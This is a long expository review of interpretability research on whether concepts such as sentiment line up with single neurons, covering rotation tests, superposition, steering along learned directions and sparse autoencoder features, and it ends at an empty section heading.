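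Szegedy and colleagues looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most. They then did the same for random directions, choosing the pictures with the largest value of v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ. In both cases, the pictures had a recognisable theme, such as digits with a rounded stroke at the top. The researchers concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, and that single neurons are no better for inspecting it than random directions.

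Their evidence was how the top pictures looked, with no score for how well a neuron or direction matched a concept. Pictures at the extreme end of any direction may well resemble each other, and people are good at finding a theme in a small group. It is harder to tell whether the direction separates that theme from everything else.

David Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single units matched concepts, using pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and parts of objects. They scored each match by intersection over union, as in the later experiments on generated pictures, and counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. They scored each layer by the number of different concepts that had a detector.

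The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, so a "detector" may cover its concept poorly. But the main test applied the same standard to two versions of one layer, the last 256-unit convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognised scenes. For the second version, the researchers rotated the layer's activation vector at random and measured the rotated coordinates as if they were units.

The rotation reduced the number of different concepts that had detectors by 80 percent. Smaller rotations reduced it by less, and the drop grew gradually with the angle. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

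The rotation removed no information, since the next layer could undo it. The two versions therefore differ only in how their coordinates relate to the concepts.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, extended the test by repeating the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of concepts dropped in both. They also retrained the upper layers on rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it, so the alignment made almost no difference to how well the later layers could learn the task.

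They also found an example that helps explain the disagreement with Szegedy's group. The top pictures for one random combination of units consistently showed heads, but over the full set of pictures the combination scored lower than the best single head unit, so the top pictures had made it look like a better head detector than it was.

AlexNet has no gates, so gates are not necessary for concepts to line up with single neurons. But AlexNet also operates on each coordinate separately, by setting negative activations to zero. A unit that carried (A − B)/√2 would output zero whenever B exceeded A, and the next layer could not recover A from that unit. Carrying A and B in separate units avoids this interference, as it does with gates.

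Training can also affect how well a network's units match concepts, even when the basic architecture is the same and accuracy barely changes. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, the number of concepts with detectors dropped considerably, although accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that the rescaling lets a network rotate its coordinates more freely as it learns.

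### Recurrent networks without gates

Isolating the effect of gates requires comparing gated and ungated recurrent networks. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2019) made this comparison on a toy task in *Understanding Feature Selection and Feature Memorization in Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each step, the network receives an information bit, +1 or −1, and a flag. The flag is on at exactly one step, and at the end the network must report the bit it received at that step.

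Zhu and colleagues proved that an LSTM can solve this with a single neuron, because its gates can open when the flag is up and close afterwards. An ungated, or "vanilla", network can't. It computes its new state as

s_t = tanh(W x_t + U s_{t−1} + b),

with the same weights at every step. To store the flagged bit, a single neuron must respond strongly to its input, but to protect the bit afterwards, it must respond weakly.

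With two neurons, the vanilla network succeeds by giving them different jobs. The proof simplifies tanh to a function that leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything beyond them. One neuron loads the bit:

loader = cut(0.5 × bit + 2 × flag − 2).

Without the flag (flag = 0), the sum is −1.5 or −2.5, so the loader sits at −1 whatever the bit is. With the flag (flag = 1), it becomes 0.5 or −0.5 and so reveals the bit. The other neuron stores the result:

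store = cut(previous store + 0.5 × previous loader + 0.5).

While the loader is at −1, the last two terms cancel and the store keeps its value. One step after the flag, the store moves from 0 to 0.75 for a bit of +1 or to 0.25 for a bit of −1, and it stays there. (These numbers are one choice that satisfies the conditions in the proof.)

The cut-off works as a makeshift gate. It blocks the irrelevant bits for one neuron at a time, so loading and storing need separate neurons. Zhu and colleagues found that vanilla networks with tanh split the work similarly, so ungated recurrent networks can have their own reasons to favour separate neurons. The gated network could combine loading and storing in one neuron, so gates do not always lead to more specialisation.

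In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared an LSTM, two other gated designs and a vanilla network, each trained to classify the sentiment of real reviews from three collections. They searched for states that stay almost unchanged when the network receives no input.

These states lay roughly along a line. Positive words pushed the network's state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the state kept a running count of the evidence. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, movement along this line took on the order of 1,000 words to fade. The average review had about 175 words, so the count could last to the end. Nearly all the networks worked this way, including vanilla RNNs.

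A network can therefore store sentiment along one direction without gates. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the state as a whole, so their study does not show how close that direction was to any neuron's axis. They found the activity of individual LSTM neurons "inscrutable" at a glance, which does not suggest that one neuron carried most of the sentiment information.

Their networks also had less need to separate concepts than OpenAI's did. They learned only to output a sentiment label, whereas a network that predicts text must also keep track of spelling, grammar and subject matter. Since the sentiment networks had little else to store, their forget gates would have had little to erase while keeping sentiment.

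The same kind of analysis could test the conjecture about gates. If memory passed only through the forget gate, a small change d in the cell state would become f ⊙ d at the next step. If each neuron had a different gate value, only changes along an axis would keep their direction, and the longest-lasting change would be along the axis of the neuron with the highest gate value. An LSTM's other connections can tilt that direction away from the axis. A vanilla network has only such connections, with no forget gate to favour the axes. If the conjecture is right, the cosine between the longest-lasting direction and its nearest axis should therefore be higher in an LSTM than in a vanilla network.

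No published experiment appears to have trained gated and ungated recurrent networks on the same text and compared how closely concepts line up with their neurons. Another useful comparison would be an LSTM with one forget value shared by all neurons. It could still keep or erase its memory, but its forget gate would no longer favour any set of coordinates. The rotating LSTM in *RotLSTM* would also be useful, since its learned rotations weaken the connection between the gates and fixed axes.

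### The training method as another cause

In a transformer with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 residual stream coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. The residual stream is the vector to which each layer adds its output. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices that could absorb any rotation, so the architecture should give no coordinate a special role, and the cause may lie elsewhere.

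Researchers tested whether extreme activations line up with individual coordinates by measuring kurtosis, a statistic that is higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. If a vector is built from many random directions, its coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis. Rotating the same activations at random lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values did line up with the coordinates.

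The researchers then ruled out two likely causes of the extreme values. One was the model's normalisation step, which treats coordinates slightly differently from rotated ones. The extreme values remained when the researchers replaced this step with a version that works the same under any rotation. The other was rounding error, but models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well as the original.

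That left Adam, a popular training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. This treats the existing coordinates differently from rotated ones, even if the network itself does not. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that, in a follow-up experiment with a 12-million-parameter model, the privileged basis disappeared when stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling, replaced Adam.

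These experiments concern unusually large values, and a coordinate with large values need not represent a recognisable concept. They also tested transformers rather than LSTMs. Still, Adam was already common in 2017, so some of the alignment that Radford and colleagues attributed to gates could have come from Adam instead. Training the same LSTM with and without Adam would show how much Adam contributed.

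## Does a neuron that steers well stand for only one concept?

A neuron can steer one concept cleanly and still represent others, but steering experiments are bad at revealing the others. Experimenters set the neuron's activation themselves, so they learn nothing about which inputs normally activate it. They also see its effects only in the kind of output they generate, and some effects hardly show there.

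### A second effect that a review would hide

A language model gives every possible next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) a score called a logit. It then turns the logits z into probabilities with the formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies the top of this fraction by e², or about 7.39.

Suppose that setting a neuron to a high value adds 2 to the logit of "great" and also adds 2 to the logit of an unrelated markup token, such as the tag that starts a table row on a web page. At some point in a review, "great" has a probability of 5 percent and the markup token 0.01 percent. After the change, the probabilities have to be divided by a new total,

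0.05 × 7.39 + 0.0001 × 7.39 + 0.9499 ≈ 1.32.

The probability of "great" rises to about 28 percent, and that of the markup token to about 0.06 percent.

The neuron makes both tokens 5.6 times as likely, but a reader would notice only the enthusiasm. If the markup token had a 0.056 percent chance of appearing at each word, it would appear about once in 1,800 words. The five positive samples that Radford and colleagues printed contain about 140 words, and a reader would have an 8 percent chance of seeing the token in a text of that length.

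In the source code of a web page, the starting probabilities could be reversed. The same change would then raise the markup token from 5 to 28 percent and leave "great" at 0.06 percent. Someone who experimented only on web pages would have just as much evidence for calling this a markup neuron.

Comparing the logits before and after the change would show both effects at once, because each logit moves by 2 in either setting. This check is less useful for the review model, which predicts one byte at a time. Tone emerges only over many bytes, so a researcher would have to compare long stretches of text.

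### What the early tests could have revealed

OpenAI's network was trained only on reviews and generated only reviews, which limits the second meanings the neuron was likely to have. Concepts that matter only in legal text or computer code would not have helped the network model reviews. But the same neuron could also have represented something else that varies between reviews, such as product type, length or punctuation.

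Three of the five printed positive samples contain exclamation marks, and none of the five negative ones do. Perhaps people write this way when they are pleased, in which case the exclamation marks belong to the concept. Or the neuron may affect punctuation separately. The difference could also be luck. If the neuron's setting had no influence on exclamation marks, there would still be a one in twelve chance that all three samples containing them were positive. Radford's team reported no comparison of punctuation, length or subject matter that could settle this.

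The classification tests also don't rule out a second concept. A second concept lowers a neuron's accuracy only if it interferes with classifying sentiment. If something unrelated set the neuron to the wrong value in one review out of a hundred, accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. The neuron could respond to several such unrelated concepts and still classify 92.30 percent of film reviews correctly, as it did.

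Even researchers who study a neuron's inputs directly can miss a rare second meaning. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) collected up to 100 text passages that strongly activated each neuron in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. To group the passages, Foote multiplied the vector that enters the neuron, coordinate by coordinate, by the neuron's input weights. Passages that activate the neuron for the same reason should then give similar results. For one neuron, passages showing its common behaviour outnumbered those showing a rarer one by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read ten of these passages at random would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing only the common behaviour.

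### Side effects in generated pictures

Unintended changes are easier to see in pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied them in *Difference-in-Differences* (2020), using a network that generates images of conference rooms, the kind of network David Bau's group had used. For each type of object, they switched off the 20 units with the largest average causal effect on it.

Ceiling lights disappeared without obvious damage to the rest of the room. Chairs shrank only a little. Paintings also disappeared, but new doors and windows appeared.

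It would be natural to conclude that the painting units also represent doors and windows, perhaps by suppressing them. Liu and colleagues traced the side effect to a different part of the network, a step called pixel normalisation. At each position in the picture, this step divides the activation aⱼ of every unit by a measure of the overall activation there:

bⱼ = aⱼ / √((a₁² + … + a_M²)/M + ε).

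M is the number of units, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If four units have activations (6, 2, 2, 2), the average of their squares is 12, so normalisation divides each activation by √12, or about 3.46, and gives (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). If we switch off the first unit, the average of the squares falls to 3 and the divisor to 1.73, which gives (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15). Switching off one unit has doubled the normalised activations of the other three, even though their original activations are still 2.

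To isolate this effect, Liu's team ran the generator with and without the ablation, each time fixing the divisors in layers 4 to 13 at their values from either the original or the ablated picture. By comparing the four combinations, they separated the effect of the missing units from that of the changed normalisation. They concluded that normalisation fills the area the removed object had occupied.

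What fills the area after an ablation depends on how the network's units contribute to each object. Many units contribute about equally to chairs, so normalisation can amplify the remaining ones and preserve the chairs. The units for paintings and lights have more concentrated effects, so both objects are easy to remove. When the paintings were removed, the units for some other objects gained so much influence that those objects appeared instead.

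A side effect is therefore not proof that a neuron has a second meaning. A door can replace a painting even if no painting unit carries any information about doors. The logit example shows a milder version of this, in which every token other than "great" and the markup token loses about 24 percent of its probability because the probabilities must add up to 1. To find a real second meaning, a researcher has to separate a neuron's own effects from this kind of competition.

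### Superposition

Researchers had seen neurons with several meanings in image networks before or around the time OpenAI described its sentiment neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning back to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. It also cites a 2017 example from Olah and colleagues, a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

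The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more than m features, some of them must overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by a team at the AI company Anthropic, describes small networks that have to compress n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

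h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The vector x contains the features. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a learned offset. ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The trade-off is easiest to see without the ReLU. The loss then behaves roughly like

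Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The first sum measures the loss from leaving features out, and it shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The second measures interference, which arises when two directions overlap and the presence of one feature looks like a small amount of the other. In this linear version, adding an extra feature never lowers the first sum by more than it raises the second. The best solution therefore gives the m most important features directions at right angles and drops the rest.

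The ReLU can make an overlap between features harmless. If feature i is present alone and its direction points partly away from that of feature j, the network computes a negative value for j, and the ReLU changes it to zero, which is correct. Errors arise mainly when several features are present together, which happens less often when features are sparser.

The Anthropic team trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the others. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

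Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a smaller case with two features and a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores

h = f₁ − f₂.

The network reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and the network misses both. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only f₁ and always outputting zero for f₂ gives an error of p, so sharing h between the two features gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2. If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, the error without sharing is 0.01, fifty times the 0.0002 with sharing.

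Suppose an experimenter who knows only about f₁ sets h := 1. The network reads f₁ as 1 and f₂ as 0, so the steering looks perfect even though the neuron stores two unrelated features. The experimenter could discover f₂ by setting h to −1, or by steering on inputs that contain f₂ and noticing that it vanishes.

OpenAI tried both ends of the sentiment neuron's range, and both affected the tone. That counts against the simplest version of this arrangement, in which one end represents praise and the other represents something unrelated. The neuron could still be one of several that jointly store a larger number of features.

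### Which features get a neuron of their own?

The networks above can rotate h freely, so their individual neurons have no special role. *Toy Models of Superposition* also describes a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), which acts on each neuron separately. In this version, features lined up with neurons. The table describes networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons.

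| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons store |
|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | One feature each |
| 20 to 50 percent | Three neurons store one feature each; two share three others |
| 15 percent | Two neurons store one feature each; three share five others |
| 12 percent | One neuron stores one feature; four share six others |
| 5 to 8 percent | All five neurons share eight features |
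| 4 percent or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

The same network can therefore contain neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. In the middle rows, the features that have their own neurons are the most important ones.

These solutions are tidy partly because the Anthropic team trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, though it says typical solutions were often similar. The hidden ReLU also does nothing useful in this task, and training will find weights that avoid its effect where possible. The team considers it very unclear how much of its toy models' behavior carries over to real networks.

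If something similar happens in real networks, sentiment in product reviews is a good candidate for its own neuron, because it is important for predicting the text and present in nearly every review. Rarer concepts in the same network would be more likely to share neurons. The clean result for sentiment would then be real, but it would be a poor guide to the network's other neurons.

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues analysed a related model in which feature sharing depends on the features' kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve. According to Shi and colleagues, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3. If it is below 3, a feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

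A feature that equals +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2, and zero otherwise has a kurtosis of p/p², or 1/p. The kurtosis is 100 if the feature is present in one text out of a hundred, and 1, the lowest possible value, if every text is clearly positive or negative. Radford's team showed that the sentiment neuron's final values on film reviews form two well-separated peaks, but those reviews exaggerate the separation because the collection leaves out middling scores. A whole dimension also need not lie along a single neuron's axis, so something like the gates is still needed to explain the alignment.

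### Several meanings without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. In the example of the tilted arrows for sentiment and formality, both neurons responded to both concepts, although the layer stored no more features than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by how neurons respond.

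Chance during training can also give a neuron several meanings. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights can place several features close to the same neuron, and training that favours sparse activations or adds noise can then keep them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that Lecomte's team proved neurons can end up with several meanings this way even when they outnumber features.

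The arithmetic of shared birthdays shows why spare neurons don't prevent collisions. If 100 features each landed on one of 1,000 neurons at random, there would be 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We would expect about five shared pairs, although at least 900 neurons would remain unused. (Real training does not assign features completely at random, so this is only an illustration.)

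Some neurons may seem to mix concepts only because of how researchers count meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will be active in texts about rivers and in texts about money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that such shared word forms can distort measures of how many concepts a neuron represents. Observers may also miss a broader concept that covers all of a neuron's responses. For example, a neuron that responds to weddings, funerals and graduations may look mixed to someone who hasn't considered that it could represent ceremonies.

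A measure of overlap needs a baseline for the same reason. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports an overlap of more than 60 percent between the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations on positive film reviews and the 30 percent with the highest activations on negative ones. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30 percent. But both kinds of review are about films, so a neuron that responded only to films would appear in both sets. The overlap shows that many strongly active neurons do not separate positive from negative reviews, but it does not show that they have several unrelated meanings.

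### One BERT neuron, three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron can appear to have one clear meaning in one collection of texts and a different one in another. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and kept the 768 values that its final layer produced for each sentence as a whole. The collections were questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, random Wikipedia text, and novels.

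The main example is neuron 221. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set of sentences on its own would have suggested a simple label for the neuron.

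To see how common this was, the team had two people read each set of ten sentences and look for shared patterns. The readers did not know whether the sentences had been chosen for strong activation or at random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and in 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Random directions did as well as neurons, with readers finding patterns in 82 percent of their sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. The four collections occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in a collection along any direction are likely to be neighbours with a common theme. The most extreme sentences in another collection will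 be different. The number of patterns also depended on the reader, as one found 0.56 per set on average and another found 1.6.

A small part of what the neurons encoded was consistent across collections. The team sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, and for 1.9 percent in all four at once. Given the single-collection rates, only about 0.5 percent would have done so in all four if the collections had been unrelated.

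Unlike the LSTM experiments, this one used BERT, whose final values are a normalised version of its residual stream. We expect less alignment with individual neurons there than in an LSTM, and the equal scores of neurons and random directions fit that expectation. The readers also saw only the most extreme sentences for each neuron or direction, and the team did not change any neurons.

The sentiment neuron has passed a harder test than neuron 221. Donnelly and Roegiest found that a threshold on its activation separates positive from negative reviews across four whole collections, not just at the extremes. But all four consist of film or product reviews, which resemble each other far more than Quora questions resemble novels. Nobody in the early studies reported running the network on news, fiction or code to see what else activates the neuron. Such text would be unfamiliar to a network trained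 on reviews, so the neuron might respond to it by accident, but any responses unrelated to sentiment would still be evidence against the claim that it responds to sentiment alone on every input.

### Alignment, influence or a single meaning?

The early experiments' strongest evidence is for a causal effect. Overwriting one neuron changed past tense to present in 67 percent of cases, and switching off 20 chosen units repaired defective pictures, while switching off random units had no effect. The evidence is weaker for the sentiment neuron because it rests on ten printed samples and a reimplementation that responded on one collection of reviews but not the other.

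The evidence that concepts align with single neurons is more uneven. If the sentiment direction were randomly oriented, a single neuron would almost never predict sentiment as accurately as OpenAI's did, and rotating an image classifier's activations destroyed most of its concept detectors. Steering is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems, because Anthony Bau's team had to push some tense neurons far outside their normal range.

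Neither result implies that the neuron has only one meaning. In the example with h = f₁ − f₂, overwriting the neuron controls f₁ completely, and f₁ lies exactly along the neuron's axis, but f₂ lies along the same axis in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues also separate these kinds of claims, sorting claims about features into six levels. They place identifying a feature's direction at the third level and changing a model's behaviour by intervening on the feature at the fifth, and they caution that one level does not automatically imply another.

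To support the claim that the neuron represents only sentiment, OpenAI would have had to look for unintended changes in the reviews. It could have generated several thousand reviews at each setting of the neuron and compared their length, punctuation, spelling and products, using reviews with a random neuron overwritten as a control. It could also have searched the training text for passages that gave the neuron a high value without expressing approval. The name "sentiment neuron" describes the neuron's effect on a review's tone well, but without such tests, the early results give little reason to think that the neuron represents only sentiment.

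## What did the move to directions and dictionary features change?

Researchers who steer along a direction don't need the concept to line up with a single neuron. But they still have to find the direction, which brings back some of the problems of the neuron studies. A direction computed from labelled examples can include anything else that differs between those examples. A dictionary learned without labels contains tens of thousands of directions, and one team found that a hundred drawn at random steered a language model poorly.

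### A hint from the translation networks

Anthony Bau and colleagues had already found that erasing five directions hurt their English–Spanish system about as much as erasing fifty neurons. They found the directions with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares two networks as they process the same words. It has two stages:

1. In each network, find the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99 percent of the variance.
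2. Choose one direction in each network so that the two values correlate as strongly as possible across all the words. Then look for the next such pair, which has to be uncorrelated with the pairs already found.

A direction can combine all 500 neurons, so SVCCA can find information that two networks share even if it doesn't line up with any single neuron in either network. The team erased a direction by removing the part of each activation vector that lay along it. Erasing the top 50 directions made the system translate poorly.

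This is weaker evidence that directions are the better unit than it appears, because the top directions mostly identified specific words. The current word accounted for at least 55 percent of the variance in nine of the top ten directions, but in only three of the ten neurons with the closest match in another network. A system without information about which word it is translating will translate badly. The result shows that the networks spread word identity over many neurons, but it provides little evidence about how they represent tense or number. The team did not try to steer with these directions.

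### Steering by addition

To steer along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Changing a single neuron is the case in which v is that neuron's axis.

The simplest way to find v is to collect texts that express the concept and texts that don't, average the activation vectors of each group, and subtract:

v ∝ (mean of h over positive texts) − (mean of h over negative texts).

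The two-neuron layer from the beginning, in which sentiment points along (0.6, 0.8) and formality along (−0.8, 0.6), shows how this works. Suppose we have four texts with sentiment and formality at +1 or −1:

| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| Positive, formal | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Positive, informal | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Negative, formal | (−1.4, −0.2) |
| Negative, informal | (0.2, −1.4) |

The positive texts average (0.6, 0.8) and the negative ones (−0.6, −0.8). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). This is exactly the sentiment direction, although neither neuron represents sentiment alone.

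This worked because formality was balanced across the two groups. If we had only the informal positive text and the formal negative one, the difference would be (2.8, 0.4). That vector contains two units of sentiment and minus two units of formality, so steering with it would increase a text's informality as much as its positivity. Badly chosen examples therefore cause the same kind of side effect as a badly aligned neuron.

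An experimenter who wants to steer sentiment with a direction computes a single vector from examples instead of picking the best of 4,096 neurons. This removes one large source of selection, but the experimenter still has to choose the examples, the layer and the strength.

### The sentiment direction

Six years after OpenAI's sentiment neuron, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for sentiment in transformers, mainly GPT-2 small and the openly available Pythia models. It studied the residual stream, where the architecture favours no particular set of coordinates.

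Their training texts followed a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with either two positive words or two negative ones. They recorded the activations at the adjective and computed a sentiment direction in five ways, including the difference of means, the weights of a logistic regression probe, and k-means clustering, which sorts the activations into two groups without using labels.

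Distributed alignment search (DAS), the most elaborate method, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping the activation changes the model's answer as much as possible. It searches directly for an effect, as did the optimisation that David Bau's group used to choose units for trees and doors.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.024 with a random direction. The difference-of-means and probe directions were nearly identical. As Tigges and colleagues had expected for the residual stream, none of the directions was concentrated on a few coordinates. An experimenter who overwrote one coordinate at a time would probably have found no single coordinate that cleanly controlled sentiment, even though the model represents it along a line.

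To test whether the model uses the direction, the team swapped sentiment between matched pairs of texts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". If the activations are h₁ and h₂, the second text gets

h₂ − (h₂ · v)v + (h₁ · v)v.

This replaces the second text's value along v with the first text's value. If v were a neuron's axis, this would copy one neuron's activation from one text to another. The inserted value comes from a real text, so it can't lie far outside the normal range, unlike the −50 in the Chinese translation.

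The table shows how often the swap reversed the answer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The film reviews come from SST, and the team used only those the model had classified correctly.

| Direction | Template texts (% reversed) | Film reviews (% reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Difference of means | 81.8 | 17.4 |
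| k-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The film-review column is more informative, because Tigges and colleagues found every direction on template texts. It is remarkable that any of them worked on real reviews, but the simple methods reversed only about one answer in six there, so most of DAS's 53.5 percent success rate comes from optimising for the effect. With two directions instead of one, DAS's success on the reviews fell to 49.0 percent, and with three it fell to 39.4 percent, which suggests that the extra directions mostly helped it fit the templates. The team also reported the best layer for each method, which probably raises all the figures a little.

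In the 2024 version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction from a larger Pythia model as it ran, by replacing the value along that direction with its average at every word and in every layer. On SST reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On 2,000 full-length IMDB reviews, removing the sentiment direction lowered accuracy from 100 to 57 percent.

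Nobody had run this test on the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest had deleted that neuron only from a classifier's inputs, after the network had processed the text. The transformer experiment also kept the information from the rest of the model, which recovered little of it from elsewhere. However, the "single direction" is one direction per layer, and the test used a question about a review's sentiment, not the tone of generated text.

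Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on the SST reviews by 18 percentage points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. The model evidently gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. OpenAI had noticed in 2017 that its neuron's value similarly shifted at the ends of phrases and sentences.

There is less evidence from generated text. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the direction. The continuations grew steadily more negative and were extremely negative by a multiple of −17. OpenAI's experiment could not show this gradual change because it used only two extreme settings. But Tigges and colleagues tested only one prompt and gave no success rate, and they were wary of pushing the activations outside their normal range.

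The sentiment direction may not be a single concept either. Tigges and colleagues found another direction for whether a word is emotionally charged at all. If we call this direction x and the sentiment direction y, then x + y represents praise and x − y represents complaint. But we could equally well derive x and y from separate directions for praise and complaint, so the experiments can't show which pair is basic. The team also suspects that sentiment could split into several more specific features.

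### Dictionaries of features

A difference of means requires the researcher to name a concept and collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn many directions at once from unlabelled activations. Researchers designed SAEs to undo superposition.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual definition. An encoder turns an activation vector x with n coordinates into m feature activations, where m is much larger than n:

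z = f(W_enc x + b_enc).

The function f, such as ReLU, sets many of the values to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a sum of directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec.

The vectors d₁ to d_m are the dictionary, and zⱼ is the activation of feature j. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|).

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds x, and the second is an L1 penalty on the feature activations. OpenAI also used an L1 penalty when it found the sentiment neuron, but applied it to a classifier's weights. Some newer SAEs instead penalise or fix the number of active features.

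The penalty gives the dictionary a privileged basis of its own. Representing one concept with a single feature at activation 1 adds λ to the loss. Spreading it evenly over two features at right angles requires an activation of 0.71 for each, which adds 1.41λ. Training therefore favors lining concepts up with the SAE's features, whether or not the original network lines them up with neurons.

These dictionaries are large. For a version of Google's Gemma 2 whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

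Korznikov and colleagues credit two groups with the pioneering demonstrations, one led by Bricken at Anthropic in 2023 and one led by Huben. Both found features in small transformers that seemed to respond to a single subject, such as DNA sequences or legal terminology. Anthropic and others then scaled up the method, and in 2024 a team led by Templeton applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

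These features appealed to researchers because they seemed more specific than neurons. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites Bricken's and Templeton's work to say that features tend to respond to one concept each, whereas neurons in language models respond to several. It also cites a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues that measured features as more monosemantic than neurons. But a dictionary 32 times as large as the layer can give narrower concepts a feature each, and the sparsity penalty keeps features inactive most of the time. Both would make features look more specific than neurons, even if the model did not use those features.

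### Clamping a feature

Templeton's team steered by clamping, which means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure:

1. Compute the feature activations z and the rebuilt vector x̂.
2. Record the error, e = x − x̂.
3. Replace the activation z_f of the chosen feature with a constant c.
4. Decode the edited activations and add e back.

The decoder is just a weighted sum, so almost everything cancels. The edited vector is

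x′ = x + (c − z_f)d_f.

Overwriting neuron i with c has the same form as clamping a feature, with the neuron's activation in place of z_f and its axis in place of d_f. So Templeton's intervention is the 2017 experiment along a learned direction. Adding back the reconstruction error keeps a poor reconstruction from directly damaging the text. When the feature is inactive, as it usually is, z_f is zero and clamping adds c times the feature's direction.

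### A benchmark for steering

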